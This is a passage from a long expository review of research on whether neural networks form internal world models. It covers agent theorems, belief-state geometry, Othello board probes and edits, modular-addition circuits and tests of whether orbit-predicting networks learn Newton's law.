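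The theorem shows that the policy determines the probabilities, which is a weaker claim than the word "contain" in the paper's title may suggest. It doesn't show that the agent uses the probabilities to plan, and Richens and colleagues say they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A table that listed the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Its entries would have to hold accurate information about the door to be right, but the table would have no single internal state for how easily the door opens, so on Davies's account it would lack tacit knowledge. Li and colleagues likewise define a world model by a network's internal activity, and say that a network may be perfectly accurate without having one.

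Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many changes. An agent generally can't tell from the transition probabilities which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it can plan well without knowing.

### Extensions from 2026

Real agents often act partly at random, and they rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with a δ of one half could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, so nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that for agents that don't choose at random, simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in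 the earlier result.

Cifuentes proved that the theorem extends to hidden states, even when every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Since there is no time limit, it can wander at random until it has reached the door and pushed it often enough. Its only decision is which arm to raise at the start, and for that it needs only the relevant probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent had a time limit, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

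Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the demand for competence at every goal with low regret on average over a set of test goals. For worlds that the agent sees completely, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

where n is now the number of attempts, δ̄ is the average regret, and t and c are constants that depend on which bets count as nearly even. More attempts shrink the first and last terms, but the middle term shrinks only if the agent gets better. Nayebi also proved that even a perfect agent's choices don't generally settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

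For worlds with hidden states, Nayebi considered bets about future observations. Yes-or-no bets are not enough to recover the agent's probabilities. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance and one that gives it a 90% chance will both bet on rain. But if they can instead enter a lottery with a known chance of winning, the first will switch to the lottery when that chance passes 60%, and the second when it passes 90%. A series of such choices is enough to recover the probabilities.

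Nayebi's result about memory has a simple proof. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance of following one and a 10% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so on average it wins half the time. An agent that remembered the difference could win 90% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore have different memories after such histories, but only if some test depends on the difference.

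*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that don't know which of several worlds they are in. Suppose two harbours look identical at the entrance, but the rocks are on the left in one and on the right in the other. A pilot program that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something different in memory at the entrance to each. This alone doesn't mean it knows how either harbour works. The paper also proves that the local transition probabilities can be decoded from the memory if it is good enough to estimate the value of extra goals, each of which tests a one-step prediction. That assumption is close to the conclusion, since a memory that supports accurate one-step predictions contains most of what the decoder has to find.

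An agent may also be competent in only part of its world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies an agent's model one transition at a time, using only the goals that test that transition. This fits Freeborn's expectation that networks' understanding is patchy, because an agent's model could be certified for opening doors but not for opening windows.

### Predicting a hidden process

Many networks have no goals of this kind and only make forecasts. A forecaster that gives probabilities for its next observation already supplies a one-step model of its own data. It is less obvious whether the forecaster must also represent the hidden causes of the data.

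Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B, and prints a digit every second. In state A it prints a 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise a 0. In state B it prints a 1 with probability 0.2. After each digit it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. We see only the digits. If b is our probability that the machine is in state A, the best forecast for the next digit is

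P(1) = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

When the machine prints a 1, Bayes's theorem changes b to r = 0.8b / (0.2 + 0.6b). Since the machine may then switch, the new value of b is 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r). Starting from 0.5, a 1 raises b to 0.74, and a 0 after that lowers it to 0.43. If the 0 comes first, b ends at 0.57. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is 0.46 in the first case and 0.54 in the second, so counting the digits isn't enough for optimal prediction.

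Each value of b gives a different forecast, so an optimal forecaster must have information that determines b, even if nobody told it that the machine has two states. The same argument applies to machines with more states, because an optimal forecaster must distinguish two histories that lead to different probabilities for later digits. It can ignore differences that never affect the digits. For example, if both states printed a 1 half the time, it would not need to track b.

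This condition requires certain information but does not specify its form. A forecaster that stored every digit would meet it, because b can be calculated from the digits.

Adam Shai and colleagues looked for a more explicit internal model in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict sequences from machines with known hidden states. For a machine with three states, the right beliefs are three probabilities, one for each state, that add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Over many sequences, these points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a simple linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared.

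In another of their processes, different beliefs sometimes lead to the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. The network's activity still distinguished these beliefs, although this was visible only when several layers were combined. A network that computed only its next forecast would not need these distinctions, so they are better evidence of an internal model than accurate forecasts are. However, the sequences were much simpler than language, and recovering the beliefs with a linear map doesn't by itself show that the network uses them.

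*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) finds that the first layer of such networks does only part of the Bayesian calculation, because a transformer handles all earlier symbols in parallel. Later layers refine the result.

Different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same statistics, and when they do, no amount of that data can show which one produced it. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states. The networks' activity followed that description, even though the networks ran on ordinary computers. So a network may find an efficient description of its data without finding the mechanism that produced the data.

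### When accuracy loses to usefulness

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution favours useful perceptions over accurate ones. He and his colleagues formalised the argument mathematically in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash and colleagues, 2021). They compared two strategies for choosing between things that an animal can't perceive with certainty. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each perception and chooses the one with the higher payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the one with the higher average payoff.

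For example, suppose a hungry bird has to choose between a red bush and a yellow bush.

| What the bush holds | Payoff | Probability for the red bush | Probability for the yellow bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe berries | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half-ripe berries | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Poisonous berries | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A bird with the truth strategy believes the red bush holds ripe berries and the yellow bush holds half-ripe ones, so it chooses red and gets an average payoff of 6.0. A bird with the fitness-only strategy chooses yellow and averages 7.2. Over many generations, the fitness-only bird's descendants would replace the other bird's.

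The theorem considers all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. It concludes that the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. With five perceptions this is 50%, and with 101 it is 98%.

The truth strategy is a weak comparison, though, because it ignores all uncertainty. A bird that kept the full probabilities could calculate the averages of 6.0 and 7.2 and choose yellow too, and that calculation requires the correct probabilities. The example shows that acting on a single best guess is a mistake, but it doesn't show that accurate information is a handicap. The theorem still leaves open that evolution or training could give the bird just the two averages, which are all it would need for this one choice.

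In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke and colleagues replied that animals have many goals, but their perception mostly stays the same when those goals change. A stick looks much the same to someone who wants firewood and someone who wants a weapon. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between the most useful perceptions and accurate ones disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

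In the example of the two bushes, suppose the bird sometimes has parasites, which the poisonous berries kill. When it does, the payoffs are 0, 0 and 10, so the red bush scores 4 and the yellow bush scores 1. Hunger scores alone would mislead the bird. But if it has a correct score for each goal, those scores determine all the probabilities. The red bush's parasite score of 4 means that it is poisonous with probability 0.4. Its other two probabilities must add up to 0.6, and only 0.6 and 0 give a hunger score of 6.0.

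The reply depends on perception staying fixed. A bird that could switch to a separate set of perceptions for each goal would need no common picture of the bushes. When perception is fixed, having many goals constrains an agent for much the same reason as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, since each new goal rules out some inaccurate pictures that served the earlier goals. A network trained for one narrow task is like a bird that is only ever hungry. It could, for instance, predict orbits without having learned the law of gravity.

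### Whether networks converge on one model

Another argument for accuracy is based on similarities between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures or text.

Their mathematical argument assumes that the world is a series of events, and that each kind of data records these events one-to-one. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from random pairs. Under suitable conditions, the similarity that the best such network assigns to two observations a and b is

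log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose boats and gulls each appear in 10% of harbour scenes and appear together in 5%. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.01, or 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.61. If photographs and captions both record every boat and every gull, a vision network and a language network will arrive at the same number. With enough such pairs, they will arrive at the same overall map of which things are similar.

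Real captions leave things out. Suppose captions always mention visible gulls when there is no boat, but only a fifth of the time when there is one. Gulls then appear in 6% of captions, and together with boats in 1%. The ratio drops to about 1.7 and its logarithm to 0.51, so the language network would represent boats and gulls as much less closely related. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one records.

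Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing neighbours. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten items that a vision network treats as most similar to the picture and the ten that a language network treats as most similar to the caption, then counted the overlap. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks. The highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. With about a thousand items, chance would give roughly 0.01, so the networks clearly had something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

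Part of the trend toward convergence may come from the similarity measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores because of their size alone. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling which items belonged together. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on pictures still matched networks trained on text in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

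Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, found that two networks can be more similar on one set of images than on another. How well the similarity carried over depended heavily on what the networks had been trained to do.

Even the agreement that remains after these corrections might come from shared data. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording, so networks trained on this material could agree on a common mistake. Adding satellite images and medical scans would help, but those also come from instruments people designed to measure what interested them.

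Nayebi proved a convergence result that doesn't depend on any claim about reality as a whole. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither stores any distinction that the tests don't require, their memories must match except for how they are labelled. The memory they converge on depends on the tests, so two networks trained only on ordinary tides could match completely in how they model the water without either having a separate state for the moon.

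## Experiments with a board game and modular arithmetic

The theorems about capable agents rest on assumptions that few real networks meet, so researchers have also used probes and interventions to look for world models directly. This is easiest in a board game or modular arithmetic, where they know all the rules. They generate examples from the rules, train a small network only to predict, and search its internal activity for the state of the game or the steps of the calculation.

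### Predicting Othello moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a square that was black three moves ago may be white now.

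Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves such as E3 or C5. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary symbol to the network. Nothing in the data showed that C4 is next to B4, that discs have colours or that there is a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

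The first version's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time on games it hadn't seen, compared with 93.29% before training. The championship version's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. These scores don't measure how good the moves are.

Othello has only four possible first moves. To test whether the network had memorised whole games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorised games can't explain that result, but statistical patterns that carry over from one opening to another might.

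### Reading the board with probes

The researchers then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell from the network's activity whether the square was empty, black or white. Emptiness is easy to detect, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Colour is a harder test because it depends on every capture since that move.

Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes that were themselves small neural networks reduced the error to 1.7%. A powerful probe might compute the board from the moves itself, but the same kind of probe was still wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so training must have put the colours into a more accessible form.

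*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When the researchers trained linear probes to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

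"Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so recovering a piece's colour requires combining whose turn it is with whether the piece is "mine", which a weighted sum cannot do. The network's version also makes moves easier to predict, because the same capture rule then works for both players. The first linear probes looked for colour, so if the researchers had stopped there, they might have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple record of the board.

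### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this record of the board by taking unfinished games, picking one disc in each, and adjusting the network's activity until the probe classified that disc as a different colour. They had to make the change in several successive layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight legal moves, for instance, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edits and 0.12 after.

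In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the experiment's most impressive result. No list of moves in the training data could have led to those boards, so there would be no reason to expect associations between past and next moves to give the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues later got similar results with a simpler edit that adds a fixed pattern of activity for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping discs this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing discs reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

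In their later paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues add two conditions meant to exclude trivial cases. The model must not be easy to read off the input or the output. The colours of the discs plausibly meet both conditions, because they depend on long chains of captures and many different boards allow the same legal moves.

### Whether the board amounts to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, retell an analogy that Li used to explain the experiment. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the current board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

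A sceptic might compare the network to a climate model instead. Someone with the right background knowledge can find the jet stream in a climate model's simulated winds, even if the model has no variable for it. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the sceptic might ask why we should say that the network understands the board.

Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. The first is that the board is easy to read from the network, since linear probes suffice. The second is that the board's layout inside the network resembles the real one, with similar patterns of activity for neighbouring squares. The third is that the network's predictions depend on the represented board. The second reply is the weakest, because Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the same layout when they probed an untrained network, and nobody has shown that the trained network uses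 the layout.

The third reply is much better supported, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic. If someone shifted the jet stream in a climate model, the storms in its forecast would move too. So the climate model may pass the same test, and the sceptic can still deny that either system understands anything. But in making this comparison, the sceptic accepts that both systems contain something accurate that their predictions depend on. The harbour network that copied old gauge readings contained nothing like this about the moon.

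The network also nearly meets Davies's main condition for tacit knowledge, since the state of one square affects its predictions for many moves. None of this would matter to Goddu and colleagues, who regard language models as tools, because the network, unlike the crow, has no life in which its board could be useful to it.

### Seven language models

The early studies used one small network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 of those games, the versions trained from scratch made illegal choices between 36% and 74% of the time. Versions pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained from scratch, so pretraining gave no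 general advantage. All the models made more errors when predicting two moves in a row, about 3% to 6% even after training on all the random games.

Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, which examine each square separately and can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with each other instead. For a pair of models, they looked for a linear map from one model's internal activity to the other's during the same games, and they found a surprisingly close match. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

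That seems too generous. The comparison used the models' last layers, just before the prediction. Two models that give the same probabilities to the same legal moves could match there whether or not either represents the board in its earlier layers. The comparison is good evidence that different designs end up with similar internal activity, but the board-editing experiments are better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board.

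### A large collection of local rules

*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying variants of the game, defines each variant by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. The probes and edits described so far concern the board, so they don't show how the network has learned the two rules. It could have learned them in a very different form from the one in a rule book.

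*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) argues that the network relies on many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. Some units respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

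Lin and colleagues also counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty C4 followed by an opponent's disc on D4 and one's own disc on E4. In the fourth to sixth layers (counting from zero), they found units that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Many of these units covered several patterns for the same move. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

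Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the unit will be. In the layer they labelled 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced units with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units.

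In a more precise test, they switched off the units for one pattern. They then compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The units clearly matter for their own patterns, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues also cite a mechanism for tracking flipped discs that doesn't consist of rules of this kind.

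The local rules are compatible with the network representing the board. Many of them, such as a rule about C4, D4 and E4, need the state of the board as input, and others help to work out that state. The edits succeed on either reading. But the local rules are evidence against the idea that the network has learned Othello's law of capture as people learn it. People can state this law in one sentence, from which all 1,036 patterns follow. A person who knows the law could immediately play on a board of 100 squares, but a collection of patterns for 64 squares doesn't cover the added ones.

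Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post defended the network. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and can't loop back through them. It therefore has to make many checks at the same time, and an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like many local checks if all its steps ran at once. One commenter suggested that the list of rules might still be an algorithm if a short procedure could generate all of it. Such a procedure would make the network's method compact by Freeborn's compression test, but nobody has yet found one in the network's weights.

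The network may not use its internal board in the same way throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be good enough. But editing the internal board still worked in these positions, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to combine its board with shortcuts. Researchers have used a method called the inductive bias probe to study the separate question of whether it would also rely on the board when learning a new task.

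### Addition as rotation

Modular arithmetic is a cleaner case. It works like a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. To add two numbers modulo 7, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 7. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Every number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were close together. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

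The researchers worked out from the weights how it did this. The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. Let

w = 2πk/p

where p is 113 and k is a whole number, called a frequency, that sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network first represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

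cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. Here the angle is 2πk(a + b − c)/p, so the score is 1 only when p divides k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c, which means c is the right answer modulo p. Every wrong answer therefore scores less than 1.

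For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The table gives each possible answer's score for k = 1, for k = 3, and for the two together.

| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
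| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.62. The second frequency helps because it gives high scores to different wrong answers, and only the right answer scores high on both. Modulo 113, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998 with a single frequency, so close to 1 that small inaccuracies could change the result. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

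### Removing parts of the method

To check that the network gets its answers this way, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its activity and measured the effect on its error. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the error. Removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%, so the rest of the activity had apparently been adding to the error.

They also looked at the step before the final scores, where the five frequencies take up only ten directions in the network's activity, one sine and one cosine for each. Removing those ten directions raised the average error to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

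Together, the two kinds of removal show that the network needs the rotations and hardly anything else. Li and colleagues suggest that a network of this kind may have a "causally complete" world model, meaning that the internal model by itself determines the output. The Othello network's internal board isn't causally complete, because the network also uses shortcuts.

A lookup table could match all 12,769 of the network's answers, but someone would have to fill in every entry. The network learned from 30% of the answers how to produce the other 70%.

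### From memorising to a general method

Before it found the rotations, the network memorised its training questions. For thousands of rounds it answered those perfectly while failing on most of the others. Then its score on the others rose sharply. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher came across it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

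Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by removing the five frequencies at different points in training. For the first 1,400 rounds or so, this didn't affect the network's performance on the training questions, so it must have been answering them from memory. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds, removing them did more and more damage. The network was switching to rotations, although its scores on both sets of questions barely moved.

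The jump came in the last phase, between about 9,400 and 14,000 rounds. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. The rotations needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had until then interfered with the general method on new questions.

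For about 8,000 rounds, a general method was forming inside a network that still failed the test. Philosophers usually worry about the opposite case, in which a system succeeds without an accurate model. The addition network shows that a poor score doesn't prove a model is absent either, because something else in the network may be masking its effect on the output.

The researchers' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure toward simplicity. When the networks had enough training questions, the delay disappeared and both scores improved together. These results fit Freeborn's view that training tends not to consolidate a patchwork of partial solutions unless engineers add a pressure to do so.

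### Other methods for the same sums

Networks don't always add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings lead to different mechanisms. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies, while simpler one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks that lack attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can add without using the trigonometric identities.

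The first of these papers proposes that the different mechanisms all implement a single abstract algorithm. At a less abstract level, many of them share periodic, wave-like features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a very different kind of system, an image generator, on sums in which the numbers were pictures. The generator also learned periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities. We should expect this if the features come from the problem itself, because modular numbers run in a circle whatever kind of network is adding them.

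Multiplication seemed to be an exception. Networks could learn to multiply modulo a prime, but researchers who looked for a few strong frequencies found a confusing mixture of all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to the way they had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, 3⁶ = 1

To multiply 5 by 4 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3 and add their exponents, which are also 5 and 4. The sum is 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat after six steps, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 also leaves a remainder of 6. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, a few clear frequencies appeared, and they found that the network was again adding rotations.

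The same thing had happened with "black" and "mine" in Othello. In both cases, researchers first described the network's activity in the terms most natural to people, which made it look far messier than it was. Hooker and Hooker wondered whether pages that no human could read might still contain Newton's law. In these two small cases, the network contained an accurate model before anyone could read it.

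### From small networks to large ones

These networks had unusually favourable conditions. Their worlds followed exact rules, and the training examples sampled those worlds evenly. The Othello network trained on championship games had far fewer games to learn from, and experts choose their moves strategically. Its record of the board was much less accurate, with a lowest probe error of 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Ordinary text is less regular than either set of games.

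Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with only one task, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models can rely on rules of thumb even for arithmetic. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They think the most we can hope for in a general-purpose system is local models that each work only for certain topics.

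Researchers can still edit the internal states of large models. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot made by Anthropic, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the chatbot wrote that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model writes, but this test is much less strict than the Othello one, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal after a disc changes colour, and no such rule determines what a chatbot should write after its bridge pattern is strengthened.

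## Experiments with planetary orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Later that century Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet toward the sun. Its strength is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet and a heavy star, both accounts give the same path. But Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits, while Newton's laws also cover cannonballs, tides and satellites, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* points out. So researchers can train a network until it predicts orbits almost perfectly, then test which account it has learned, if either.

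The two accounts lead to different calculations. Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). With no force, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves that point toward the star by about 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. This method needs only the last two positions and the force. Kepler's method fits an ellipse to many earlier positions and continues along it.

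### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times the sun's mass. They recorded the position of each body weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a symbol, which gave 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer on this data. It had 109 million weights, roughly as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

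The network's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). Their average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

These scores can't show whether the network used forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another because planets have much less mass than their star. It computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's account was therefore exactly right in the simulation, and learning Newton's instead could not have made a network's predictions more accurate.

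### The forces it predicted

Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a new task. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the direction and relative strength of the force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas.

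| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the equations resembles Newton's law, and three don't include distance at all. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to predictions from a simple method with direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

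Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be stronger than the formulas support. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule. The changing formulas are good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network had several different laws.

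The network also couldn't infer a planet's mass, m₁, from the positions, because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. The force is proportional to m₁, however, and the comparison method received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including the true force at two points of every test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses in that system.

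A further experiment deals with the problem better. They trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their motions reveal the masses. The formula search now returned

F ∝ m₁ / exp(r)

This force at least grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance. But doubling the distance from 10 to 20 would make it about 22,000 times weaker, while Newton's force would become four times weaker.

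### The same test for language models

Newton's law appears many times in the text that language models are trained on, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without telling the models what the values represented.

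Anyone who guessed the rule could have solved the task with a pocket calculator. In the printed example, the planet's number at (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000291. Multiplying that by its squared distance from the sun, about 728, gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656, so the number should be 0.0212 / 656, or 0.0000323.

Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas for them than for the orbit network, but again did not find Newton's law. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, so they failed to recognise where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might well pass it.

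### The inductive bias probe

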